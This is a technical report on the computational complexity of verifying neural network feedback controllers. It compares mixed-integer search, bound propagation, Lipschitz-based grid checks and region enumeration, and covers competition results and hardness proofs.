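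To prove that $u$ never exceeds 1.2, the solver has to split on the first unit. If the unit is inactive, it outputs 0 and the second unit can only subtract from that, so $u \le 0$. If it is active, it outputs $x$ and the second unit outputs at least $x - 1$, so $u \le 1$. The active branch contains two regions, but one linear program proves the bound for both, so the solver doesn't need to split on the second unit. In a network with 100 units that may switch, a branch that fixes ten of them covers up to $2^{90}$ activation patterns.

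The amount of splitting also depends on the limits $\ell$ and $m$. If the program had used −10 and 10 for the first unit instead of −1 and 3, the chord would have height 5.5 at $x = 1$, and even $u \le 2$ would require a split. Restricting $x$ to between 0.5 and 3 makes the first unit always active, which removes its variable and the region (0, 0) before the search begins.

### Solve times for a power converter

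Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, verify a network by comparing it with a reference controller already known to be stable. The reference uses model predictive control, which chooses each command by solving an optimisation problem over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon). This can be too slow for cheap hardware, so engineers train a network to imitate it. If the reference tolerates errors in its commands up to a certain size, and the network's commands never differ from the reference's by more than that, the stability guarantee also holds for the network.

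A mixed-integer program finds the largest difference over all states. The reference also needs 0-or-1 variables, one for each inequality in its optimisation problem, to indicate whether that inequality limits the solution.

The main example is a power converter with two state variables, a current and a voltage. The reference controller tolerates errors of up to 0.1, and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units stayed within 0.073 of that controller's output everywhere. This proves that the loop converges to a small set around the equilibrium, where a linear controller can take over.

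Schwan and colleagues then measured how solve time grows, using the commercial solver Gurobi with 32 threads. With a horizon of ten steps, the time grew exponentially with both the number of hidden layers and the number of units per layer. With four hidden layers, it also rose as the horizon went from 5 to 20 steps, because a longer horizon adds inequalities. They infer that deep networks are quicker to verify than wide ones, since depth adds more expressive power per unit. That may be right, but these tests did not compare networks of equal accuracy.

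They also concede that, in the worst case, their method scales worse than listing the affine pieces of the reference controller. The list can grow exponentially with the number of inequalities, and the search can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units as well. The search does better only when the solver skips most of the pieces.

### Whether the number of state variables matters

Schwan and colleagues remark that the complexity does not depend on the state dimension, so the method does not necessarily suffer from the curse of dimensionality. This is true of the network's 0-or-1 variables, because a network with 16 hidden units needs at most 16 of them for any number of inputs. The whole problem, however, is not quite independent of the state dimension. If every state variable has an upper and a lower limit at each planned step, one more state variable adds about 20 inequalities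 at a horizon of ten, each with its own 0-or-1 variable.

A more serious objection is that the number of 0-or-1 variables only sets an upper limit on the search. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible patterns, but the number that occur depends on the input dimension. A single hidden layer of ten units has at most 11 patterns when there is one input, since each unit switches at one point on a line, but all 1,024 can occur when there are ten inputs. In Jouret and colleagues' tests, networks with the same number of hidden units had about 220 times as many regions with eight state variables as with two.

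In a network with one hidden layer, the linear program rules out every branch that contains no input, so at any stage the surviving branches cannot outnumber the patterns that occur (ignoring ties, where a unit's sum is exactly zero). The worst-case search for these networks is therefore short when $d$ is small and can get much longer as $d$ grows, even though the number of variables stays the same.

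With several hidden layers, a branch can survive even if it contains no input, because the triangles in the earlier layers allow combinations that the real network never produces. This may partly explain why Schwan and colleagues saw exponential growth with only two state variables. The number of regions probably doesn't explain it alone, because in Jouret and colleagues' tests with two state variables, doubling the width only about doubled the number of regions. The reference controller's variables may also have contributed.

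Schwan and colleagues tested only plants with two state variables, so their experiments neither support nor contradict the remark. Testing it would require networks of a fixed size on plants of increasing dimension.

### Bound propagation

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, say that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks. They point instead to tools that verify networks without a plant. These tools replace the linear program with a calculation that runs well on graphics cards. One of them is alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues apply to control.

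The tool places each unit that may switch between two lines. The upper line is the chord from the mixed-integer encoding, and the lower line is $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the network's output, the tool works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units.
2. Replace each unit by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
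3. Write the weighted sums $z$ in terms of the previous layer's units, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is an affine function of the inputs that is never below the network's output anywhere in the box. Its maximum is at a corner of the box, and the signs of its coefficients show which one. For the clamp, the calculation gives

$$u(x) \le \tfrac34(x+1) - \alpha(x-1).$$

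With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 3, no better than bounding the two units separately, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 2. With $\alpha = \tfrac34$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 1.5, the same as the linear program's. The tool searches for good values of $\alpha$ by gradient descent, and Akinwande and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as competitive with those from linear programs.

A backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and Li and colleagues report that a graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Sine, product and tanh units can be bounded between lines just as ReLUs can, so the plant, the controller and the certificate can be bounded together as a single function, which gives tighter bounds than treating them separately. In $V(x(t+1)) - V(x(t))$, for example, both terms depend on the same state, and separate bounds would combine the worst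 case of one with the worst case of the other.

### Splitting inputs and splitting units

If the bound is too loose, the tool can halve the box. Halving the clamp's range gives one box from −1 to 1 and another from 1 to 3. In the first box, the second unit is always inactive and the first unit's chord reaches a height of 1. In the second box, both units are active and $u = 1$ throughout. This single split lowers the bound from 1.5 to the true maximum of 1.

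Smaller boxes help because fewer units switch inside them and the units that still switch have smaller triangles. The widest gap between the chord and the ReLU is $-\ell m/(m-\ell)$, which halves when $\ell$ and $m$ halve. With several inputs, the tool can cut either the longest side of the box or the side whose length times the slope of the affine bound is largest. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, though they say it is not always better.

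Alternatively, the tool can split on a unit, as a mixed-integer solver does. A plain backward pass uses only part of the information from such a split. When the clamp's first unit is active, its output is $x$, and $x$ cannot be negative. But the pass still lets $x$ range from −1 to 3, so its lower bound on the output is −1. A refinement called beta-CROWN uses the condition $x \ge 0$ by subtracting $\beta x$ from the output, where $\beta$ is now a multiplier that can take any non-negative value. Since $\beta x$ is never negative on this branch, the result is still a valid lower bound, and $\beta = 1$ raises it from −1 to 0. In a larger network, each split unit has its own multiplier, and the tool adjusts the multipliers together with the $\alpha$s.

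Input splitting brings back exponential growth with dimension when the bound is loose in every direction. If each side of the box must be cut into eight, two inputs give 64 boxes and six give 262,144. The search needs fewer boxes when only a few inputs affect the bound much, or when the property holds by a wide margin over most of the range, so that large boxes can be verified without splitting. When the property holds narrowly everywhere and depends on every input, the search does no better than a uniform grid.

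Unit splitting avoids this multiplication by dimension, but the number of branches can double with every unit that may switch. It also doesn't tighten the linear bounds on a sine in the plant's equations, which tighten only when the sine's input range narrows. Input splitting therefore suits a controller with a few state variables and hundreds of units, while unit splitting suits one that has to withstand changes to thousands of pixels.

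Akinwande and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called CLIPPER. It treats several time steps of the loop as one function, and each split either fixes a unit of the controller or cuts the range of a state variable at some time step. The algorithm bounds the plant's nonlinear functions between surfaces that it builds from values on a grid. Dimension can therefore matter here too, but it depends on the number of variables that appear together in one function, which can be much smaller than the number of state variables.

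For networks of smooth units, a bound on curvature can reduce the number of splits. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks designed so that such bounds are easy to compute. If the curvature is at most $K$, a linear approximation taken at the centre of a ball of radius $r$ is off by at most $Kr^2/2$. Halving $r$ divides this error by four, whereas it halves the margin that a Lipschitz bound needs. The paper reports that the tighter bounds prune the search drastically and only slightly increase the computation for each box. The method doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, because their slope jumps at the border between regions.

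### Checking a Lyapunov function on a box

Bound propagation works on boxes, but a Lyapunov function usually meets its conditions only on a rounder set, such as the states where $V(x) < \rho$ for some number $\rho$. Requiring $V$ to decrease throughout the surrounding box would often fail even for a valid certificate. Li and colleagues therefore check that every state $x$ in the box $\mathcal{B}$ satisfies at least one of two conditions:

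- $V(x) \ge \rho$, or
- the next state is in $\mathcal{B}$ and $V$ there is at most $(1-\kappa)V(x)$.

A trajectory that starts in $\mathcal{B}$ with $V < \rho$ then stays in $\mathcal{B}$ while $V$ keeps falling, so the trajectory converges to the equilibrium. The tool can also discard any part of the box where $V$ is clearly above $\rho$ without evaluating the plant dynamics.

Verification is difficult near the equilibrium because $V$ and its decrease both shrink to zero there, so the margin may be smaller than the error in the bounds, however small the boxes are. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in one of their discrete-time examples. In continuous time, they exclude a small set around the equilibrium and prove that trajectories enter that set and stay there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the equilibrium. Their worked Lyapunov examples have two state variables.

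### Results from the 2026 competition

Tests with more state variables come from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools. The tools check whether a loop reaches or avoids a set within a fixed time, usually a few seconds, so the problems do not involve certificates. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools, all run on the same server, on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers.

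None of the four tools lists affine regions. CROWN-Reach combines bound propagation for the controller with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion, and splits the starting set into boxes. CORA and JuliaReach follow sets of states through time in other ways, and also split the starting set when necessary. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as updating its command continuously, so its times are not comparable with the others. In the table's first column of figures, the second number is the number of state variables that can vary at the start.

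| Benchmark | State variables (varying at start) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 (4) | 9 s | 3 s, 12 boxes | 66 s, 240 boxes |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 (2) | 412 s | 135 s, 640 boxes | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 (2) | 2 s | 22 s, 25 boxes | 8 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 (4) | not proved | 67 s, 225 boxes | 825 s, 72 boxes |
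| Attitude control | 6 (6) | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 (6) | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 boxes | not proved |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of these times. Attitude control has six, but it was among the easiest problems because each variable starts in an interval only 0.01 wide. In the quadrotor problem, six variables each start in an interval 0.8 wide. JuliaReach could not verify that problem as posed, but did so in about 10 seconds when the intervals were made 100 times narrower.

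On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach limited the number of boxes by cutting three of the six varying inputs into eight parts and one into two, and leaving the other two whole. Cutting all six into eight would have produced 256 times as many boxes and taken about ten days at the same rate. CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach's actual run. It represents sets of states by polynomial zonotopes, curved shapes on which many of the necessary operations take polynomial time.

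Training also made a large difference. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the first controller and 25 for the second, and CORA verified the second about 180 times faster.

These results are less informative about large ReLU controllers. The attitude and quadrotor controllers use sigmoid units, and the controllers that Sasaki and colleagues describe as ReLU networks have at most four continuous state variables. No network in the competition had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. A spacecraft docking manoeuvre remains unsolved, although it has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty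 to its nonlinear safety condition, which limits speed to a fixed value plus an amount proportional to the distance from the other spacecraft. The condition is nonlinear because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares of the state variables.

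## How the work grows with input dimension

Comparing the number of cells with the number of affine regions is fairer than comparing run times from different plants, networks and computers. Both counts grow exponentially with the input dimension $d$. The base of the exponential depends on how steep the controller is relative to the margin by which the property holds for cells, and on the number of hidden units for regions.

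### Counting cells

Suppose the task is to prove that $u(x) \le t$ for every $x$ in the box $[-R, R]^d$, given a Lipschitz bound $\hat L$ in the ∞-norm. A cell of half-width $h$ passes if $u$ at its centre is at most $t - \hat L h$. If $u$ is at least $\delta$ below $t$ at every centre, a half-width of $\delta/\hat L$ is small enough, and the number of cells is about

$$\left(\frac{R\,\hat L}{\delta}\right)^{d}.$$

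With $R = 1$, $\hat L = 5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, each axis needs ten cells.

The number of hidden units does not appear in the formula. A larger network takes longer to evaluate at each centre, but it needs more cells only if its Lipschitz bound is higher. A bound that is $c$ times too large multiplies the number of cells by $c^d$, so a bound of twice the true constant requires 4 times as many cells with two inputs and 64 times as many with six. Halving the margin increases the number of cells by the same factors.

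The base can also grow with $d$. For example, the plain sum of $d$ inputs described earlier has a Lipschitz constant of $d$ in the ∞-norm.

### Counting regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on a flat surface, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. With two inputs, one can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. If $j$ lines are already there, the new line crosses each of them at most once. The crossings cut it into at most $j+1$ segments, and each segment splits one region in two. So $w$ lines make at most $1 + w + w(w-1)/2$ regions. For $d$ inputs the maximum is

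$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{w}{i},$$

where $\binom{w}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ units out of $w$.

| Inputs | Most regions, 50 units | Most regions, 100 units | Cells, 10 per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 5,051 | 100 |
| 4 | 251,176 | 4,087,976 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 18,260,636 | 1,271,427,896 | 1,000,000 |

Doubling the number of units multiplies the maximum by about 4, 16 and 70 in the three rows, which is close to $2^d$.

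A second hidden layer can divide each of the first layer's regions again. Within a region, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of $x$, so the second layer's units also switch on or off across flat surfaces. They can split the region into at most as many pieces as the first layer can make of the whole input space. With $H$ hidden layers, the maximum number of regions is of order $w^{Hd}$. Two layers of 50 units allow at most about 1.6 million regions with two inputs and about $3 \times 10^{14}$ with six. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that a layer-by-layer method can list all the regions in about $w^{Hd}$ steps, times a polynomial factor for the linear programs. Trained controllers usually have far fewer regions than these upper limits.

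The number of regions eventually stops growing, unlike the number of cells, because $w$ hidden units have at most $2^w$ activation patterns for any number of inputs. This limit is little help for networks of realistic size, since 50 units already allow about $10^{15}$ patterns.

### Two worked examples

Both examples use the box $[-1,1]^d$ and the ∞-norm. The first function is

$$u(x) = |x_1| + \dots + |x_d|,$$

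built from two ReLUs per input, and the task is to prove that it never exceeds $1.1d$. (Its maximum is $d$.)

- **Cells with the true constant.** If every input moves by at most $h$, the sum changes by at most $dh$, so the constant is $d$. At the centre of the box $u = 0$. One cell of half-width 1 therefore proves that $u \le d$, for any number of inputs.
- **Regions.** Each input can be positive or negative, which makes $2^d$ regions.
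- **Cells with the norm product.** In the ∞-norm, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The first matrix has norm 1, and the second is a row of $2d$ ones, so the bound is $2d$. The hardest cells are those in the corners of the box, where $u = d(1-h)$ at the centre. They pass if $d(1-h) + 2dh \le 1.1d$, which means $h \le 0.1$. That makes 10 cells per axis, or $10^d$.

Splitting only the cells that fail would reduce the last number, but each of the $2^d$ corners would still need its own small cell.

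The second function is a sum of zigzags, $g(x_1) + \dots + g(x_d)$. Each zigzag starts at height 0 at $x_i = -1$, climbs to 0.1 with slope 1, falls back to 0 with slope −1, and repeats this until it has 20 pieces. The task is to prove that the sum never exceeds $0.5d$.

- **Cells with the true constant.** The constant is $d$ again. At a cell's centre the sum is at most $0.1d$, so the cell passes if $0.1d + dh \le 0.5d$, or $h \le 0.4$. An axis of length 2 then needs 2.5 cells, which rounds up to 3, and the grid has $3^d$.
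- **Regions.** With 20 pieces per axis there are $20^d$.
- **Cells with the norm product.** For each input, one ReLU provides the initial slope of 1, and 19 more change the slope by 2 at each turn. The absolute weights add up to $1 + 19 \times 2 = 39$ per input, so the bound is $39d$. Now $h$ can be at most $0.4/39$, or about 0.0103, which makes 98 cells per axis and $98^d$ in all.

| Example | Method | $d = 2$ | $d = 4$ | $d = 6$ |
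|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | Cells, true constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Regions | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| | Cells, norm product | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sum of zigzags | Cells, true constant | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| | Regions | 400 | 160,000 | 64,000,000 |
| | Cells, norm product | 9,604 | 92 million | 886 billion |

In both examples, using cells takes either the least work of any method or the most, depending only on the Lipschitz bound. A better bound can remove some of the extra work. The averaged-activation formula described earlier gives a bound of exactly $d$ for the first function. For the second it gives $20d$, which reduces the grid to $50^d$ cells, still far more than the number of regions.

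Both of these functions are easier to verify one coordinate at a time than by any of the methods above, because the maximum of a sum of terms that depend on different coordinates is the sum of their maxima. This requires checking $2d$ pieces in the first example and $20d$ in the second. A typical controller cannot be split up this way because each hidden unit combines several inputs.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

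Enumeration takes about $w^{Hd}$ steps, so the network's size is raised to a power that grows with the input dimension $d$. A running time such as $2^d N^2$, where $N$ is the number of bits needed to write the network down, would be much better because the power of $N$ doesn't depend on $d$. For $N = 1{,}000$ and six inputs, $2^d N^2$ is 64 million, while $N^d$ is $10^{18}$. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ if some algorithm solves it in at most $f(d) N^c$ steps, where $f$ can be any function and $c$ is a constant.

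Early hardness proofs for neural network verification translate a logic problem into a network with one input for each logical variable, so the hard networks have many inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this leaves open how hard verification is when the number of inputs is fixed and only the number of units grows.

Froese and colleagues largely settled the question in an ICLR 2026 paper, which they extended that September. They asked whether a ReLU network's output is positive for any input, which amounts to checking whether any input violates a limit on the output. This problem is W[1]-hard in the input dimension $d$ even with one hidden layer, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.

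A sharper result follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis is that any algorithm needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to $n$. If this is true, the exponent of $N$ in the worst-case running time of any complete verifier, including one that avoids listing the regions, must grow at least in proportion to $d$. Region enumeration already has an exponent proportional to $d$ for a fixed number of layers, so it is essentially optimal in this sense.

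The word "essentially" leaves some room for improvement, because Froese and colleagues do not know whether an exponent of $cd$ with $c$ below 1 is possible. With 1,000 units in one layer and six inputs, halving the exponent would reduce the computation from an impractical $10^{18}$ steps to a routine $10^9$.

### The reduction from multicoloured clique

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a problem about graphs. Each node of a graph has one of $k$ colours, and the problem is to choose one node of each colour so that an edge joins every two chosen nodes. Such a choice is a multicoloured clique. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm for this problem needs a number of steps whose exponent grows at least in proportion to $k$. Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a ReLU network as follows:

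1. Give every node a whole number such that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For six nodes, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 work.
2. Give the network one input per colour. Setting an input to a node's number means choosing that node.
3. For each colour, build a function of its input that is zero except for a spike of height 1 at each of that colour's numbers. The spikes fall to zero at a distance of 1/8.
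4. For each pair of colours, build a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at every sum that belongs to an edge. These spikes fall to zero at a distance of 1/4.
5. Add all these functions together to get the output.

Each spike takes three ReLUs, so one hidden layer is enough. Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes 4 and 8, and the green nodes 13 and 21. There are three colours and three pairs of colours, so the output can be at most 6. If edges join the nodes 2, 4 and 13 to one another, the input (2, 4, 13) gives an output of 6. Without the edge between 4 and 13, the function for the blue-green pair has no spike at 4 + 13 = 17, and the same input gives an output of 5.

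If the output exceeds 5, the graph has a multicoloured clique. All six functions must then be positive, so each input is within 1/8 of some node's number. The sum of any two inputs is therefore within 1/4 of the sum of those nodes' numbers, and the pair's function is positive there only if an edge joins the two nodes. So the property "the output never exceeds 5" holds exactly when the graph has no multicoloured clique, and a fast verifier would also find cliques quickly.

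In this construction, the number of inputs equals the number of colours, no matter how many nodes there are. Each hidden unit depends on one or two inputs, and the weights stay moderate in size, so restricting networks to few and small weights doesn't make the problem easy.

Verification is harder for deeper networks. A deep network can treat a single input as a $k$-digit number and extract one digit per layer, so one input can represent $k$ choices. Froese and colleagues use this to show that, with no limit on depth, verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input. They also rule out running times such as $N^{H+d}$, where the depth $H$ and input dimension $d$ are added in the exponent instead of multiplied.

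A function from *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows how deep networks pack so much into one input. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying $g$ to its own output doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers of two units make 1,024 pieces. The paper uses such networks to show that the Lipschitz constant can be hard to approximate even for a quadratic program with a single parameter. Model predictive control, the kind of reference controller in the power converter example, solves programs of this type.

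### The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute too

Using cells avoids counting regions but requires a Lipschitz bound, and finding a good one can be just as hard. Froese and colleagues prove this by adding one more input, $y$, to the clique network. Increasing $y$ shifts every other input by $T$ times the increase, where $T$ is the number of functions in the sum (6 in the example). If there is a clique, all the spikes can rise together, and the slope in the direction of $y$ reaches $8T^2 = 288$. If there is no clique, at least one function is flat wherever the others rise, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $8T^2 - 8 = 280$. Computing the exact constant would therefore decide whether there is a clique, even though the network has only one hidden layer. This holds in every norm they consider, including the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the ∞-norm.

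An approximation off by 5% would not distinguish 288 from 280. But with two or more hidden layers, even approximation is hard. The original clique network can be extended by passing its output through one more unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{output} - 5)$. If there is no clique, the new network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the true constant, however large the factor, must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would also solve the clique problem.

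It follows that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time Lipschitz bound is arbitrarily loose for some networks with two or more hidden layers. This includes the norm product, which is positive for both networks, and semidefinite programs such as LipSDP. In the cell count, this means no such method can guarantee a limit on $c$, the factor by which its bound is too large.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) had already shown that the constant is hard to approximate in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, even within a factor nearly as large as the network. The newer result rules out every approximation factor and shows that the problem remains hard even with few inputs.

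### Input-convex networks

Some restricted kinds of network, such as input-convex networks, are easier to analyze. An input-convex network has no negative weights after the first layer, so its output is a convex function of its input. The sum of absolute values above is input-convex, but the sum of zigzags is not.

With one hidden layer, one can rescale the units so that every output weight is 1. The slope in any region is then the sum of the weight vectors $w_i$ of the active units, and the Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest sum that any selection of these vectors can produce:

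$$L = \max_{S} \Big\| \sum_{i \in S} w_i \Big\|_{*}.$$

The norm here is the dual of the input norm, and the difficulty of finding the best selection depends on which norm is used.

- If the 1-norm measures the input, the size of a slope is its largest coordinate in absolute value. For each coordinate, one adds up all the positive entries, then all the negative ones, and keeps the larger total. This takes $2d$ sums.
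- If the ∞-norm measures the input, the size of a slope is the sum of its absolute coordinates. There are $2^d$ ways to assign a sign to each coordinate. For each of them, the best selection includes exactly the vectors whose signed coordinates have a positive sum. Six inputs require 64 such calculations, whatever the number of units, so this problem is fixed-parameter tractable.
- In the 2-norm there is no comparable short list of directions to try.

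Froese and colleagues extend the first two results to input-convex networks of any depth, using linear programs in place of the sums. The second result is more useful for verification on a grid of cubes.

The 2-norm case remained open until August 2026. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, that computing the constant in this norm is not fixed-parameter tractable under the usual assumptions, even with one hidden layer. Their result covers every norm with a fixed rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, and it implies that enumeration is essentially optimal in those norms too. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, independently proved that the 2-norm case is hard, even when each unit has at most nine non-zero input weights. Das and colleagues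 mention two more independent proofs, one of them by an automated AI system.

Approximation is easier for these one-layer convex networks. One method replaces the $w$ weight vectors with a much smaller set, of order $d \log d/\varepsilon^2$, whose sums fill out nearly the same shape, then enumerates those sums to find $L$ to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. An older sampling method takes $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$ steps times a polynomial factor. For an accuracy of 10%, the first factor is 441 with two inputs and 86 million with six. Both methods are randomised and have a small chance of returning a wrong answer, so a strict proof cannot rely on them, but Das and colleagues cite a recent deterministic algorithm. High accuracy still takes much more computation as $d$ grows, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that the computation needed for accuracy cannot be a polynomial that is independent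 of the dimension.

These algorithms do not cover networks with one hidden layer and output weights of both signs, such as the sum of zigzags. The hardness result for approximation does not cover them either, because it applies only to networks with at least two hidden layers.

Convexity also severely restricts a controller. A brake command that rises with speed and then levels off at its maximum is not convex, so an input-convex network cannot represent it.

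### Two-level lattice networks

Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, restrict the architecture in a different way. A two-level lattice network computes $N$ affine functions $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ of the input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima:

$$u(x) = \max_{j} \min_{i \in s_j} \ell_i(x).$$

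Here $N$ is the number of affine functions, not the number of bits. ReLU layers can compute the minima and maxima because $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, so this is a multilayer ReLU network.

The network's depth does not add to the exponent. The output can switch from one affine function to another only where the two are equal, and $N$ functions have at most $N(N-1)/2$ such surfaces. The number of regions is therefore at most the number of pieces into which these surfaces divide the input space, which is of order $N^{2d}/d!$. For 20 functions there are at most 190 surfaces, and at most 18,146 regions with two inputs or about 54 million with four. For a fixed input dimension, the number of regions is polynomial in the size of the network, and so is the time to enumerate them and compute the exact set of next states for a linear plant.

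A good Lipschitz bound is also easy to find. Every slope of the network is the slope of one of the $\ell_i$, so the steepest of these slopes is a bound, and one can read it directly from the first layer's weights. The bound is exact if each $\ell_i$ equals the output on some region of the input space.

Ferlez and Shoukry emphasise that lattice networks can represent any function that a ReLU network can. But the representation may be much larger. The sum of the absolute values of $d$ inputs has a different slope in each of its $2^d$ regions, so a lattice network has to list $2^d$ affine functions, while an ordinary network needs only $2d$ hidden units. The exponential growth is then in the size of the network instead of in the verification. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, which has similar polynomial results for lattice networks and for shallow ones, notes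 as a limitation that it does not consider what functions a network of a given size can represent.

The architecture is still a good setting in which to compare cells with regions, because the Lipschitz bound takes almost no work. Ferlez and Shoukry want a box around the next states of a linear plant $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(x(t))$, accurate to within $\epsilon$. Enumerating the regions gives an exact box. A grid needs about

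$$\left(\frac{4R\,\|B\|\,\hat L}{\epsilon}\right)^{d}$$

cells, which is the earlier formula with a different margin. They conclude that enumeration is cheaper when the controller has few regions but a large Lipschitz constant, and that the grid is cheaper when it has many regions but a small constant, so that a typical cell contains many regions.

Neither method is efficient for a controller that zigzags steeply within a narrow band. If the zigzags above were 100 times as steep but no higher, each axis would have 2,000 pieces, and the Lipschitz method would need 250 cells per axis even with the true constant, although the output would stay between 0 and $0.1d$. Ferlez and Shoukry therefore bound the output on a whole box directly, and split the box into $2^d$ smaller ones only if the bound is too wide. Their program, L-TLLBox, uses a verifier for lattice networks that does not list the regions.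 In their tests, it was up to 5,000 times faster than NNV, a general tool, and its boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's.

### What the hardness results leave open for trained controllers

The hard cases are artificial, as in the closed-loop hardness results described earlier. A network that encodes a graph in hundreds of narrow spikes is not much like a trained controller.

In the example with six nodes, the inputs range from 1 to 21, the spikes give a Lipschitz bound of 48, and the margin is 1. A grid would need about 480 cells per axis, or 110 million in all, although trying eight combinations of nodes would settle the same question. With more nodes, the input range widens while the spikes stay equally narrow, so $R\hat L/\delta$ keeps rising.

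For a controller, this ratio need not rise with the size of the network. If it stays below some number $c$, the grid has at most about $c^d$ cells, each requiring one evaluation of the network, so proving a property that holds with such a margin is fixed-parameter tractable. With $c = 10$ and six inputs, the proof takes at most about a million evaluations, whatever the network's size. The ratio must be calculated from the computed Lipschitz bound, not the true constant, and the hardness results mean that a tight bound may be infeasible to compute for an arbitrary network. Training that penalises the bound avoids this difficulty but somewhat limits what the controller can do.

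A condition that keeps the number of regions small is harder to find. Froese and colleagues say this would require very specific assumptions about the network's structure, and that it is unclear which assumptions would be natural or whether trained networks satisfy them. They conclude that verification needs heuristics, special architectures, or training with verification in mind.

The lower bounds also matter less when $d$ is small, because they describe how the exponent grows with $d$. With two state variables and one hidden layer, the number of regions grows only as the square of the number of units, so a better exponent would save little. With six or more variables, the exponent dominates, and a verifier has to rely on a property the worst case lacks, such as a wide margin.

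## Which method gives the tighter answer

For a ReLU network with an affine plant, checking every affine region proves at least as much as any Lipschitz argument about the same certificate. If a Lipschitz bound proves the certificate's inequality throughout a cell, the inequality is true there, so an exact check of the regions also confirms it. A mixed-integer search that runs to completion is equally exact.

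Lipschitz arguments can fail where exact checks succeed, for three reasons. The computed bound may exceed the true constant. The true constant is the slope of the steepest region, but the proof applies it everywhere. The condition used to prove stability from the constant may also be stricter than necessary. Computing the constant more accurately helps only with the first problem.

### Three sources of looseness

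In the toy loop at the start of the report, the norm product overestimated the Lipschitz constant as 2, which was too large to prove stability, although the true constant of 1 was small enough.

A steep region can make a Lipschitz test fail on a stable loop. Suppose the loop is $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(x(t))$ and the controller outputs zero except for a spike at $x = 1$, which rises from 0 to 0.1 between 0.99 and 1 and falls back to 0 by 1.01. The controller's Lipschitz constant is 10, so the factor in the gain condition is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, far above the limit of 1. The loop is still stable, because each step reduces $|x|$ to at most 0.6 times its previous value, with the worst case at the top of the spike. Checking the four affine regions proves this. A grid of small cells with a separate Lipschitz constant for each also proves it, because the slope of 10 then counts only in the few cells that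 touch the spike.

The gain condition fails here because it would prove that any two trajectories get closer at every step, which is false for this loop and unnecessary for stability. For example, the states 0.99 and 1 move to 0.495 and 0.6, so the distance between them grows from 0.01 to 0.105.

The condition itself can also be too strict when the constant is exact and no region is unusually steep. Take

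$$x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x(t)).$$

The norm product gives the controller's true constant, 0.5, and the factor is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The loop's actual slopes are 0.9 for negative $x$ and 0.4 for positive $x$, so the loop is a contraction and therefore stable. Computing a constant for each region would not help, because the factor for positive $x$ is still 1.4. The gain condition does not account for the sign of the command, which here pushes the state towards zero.

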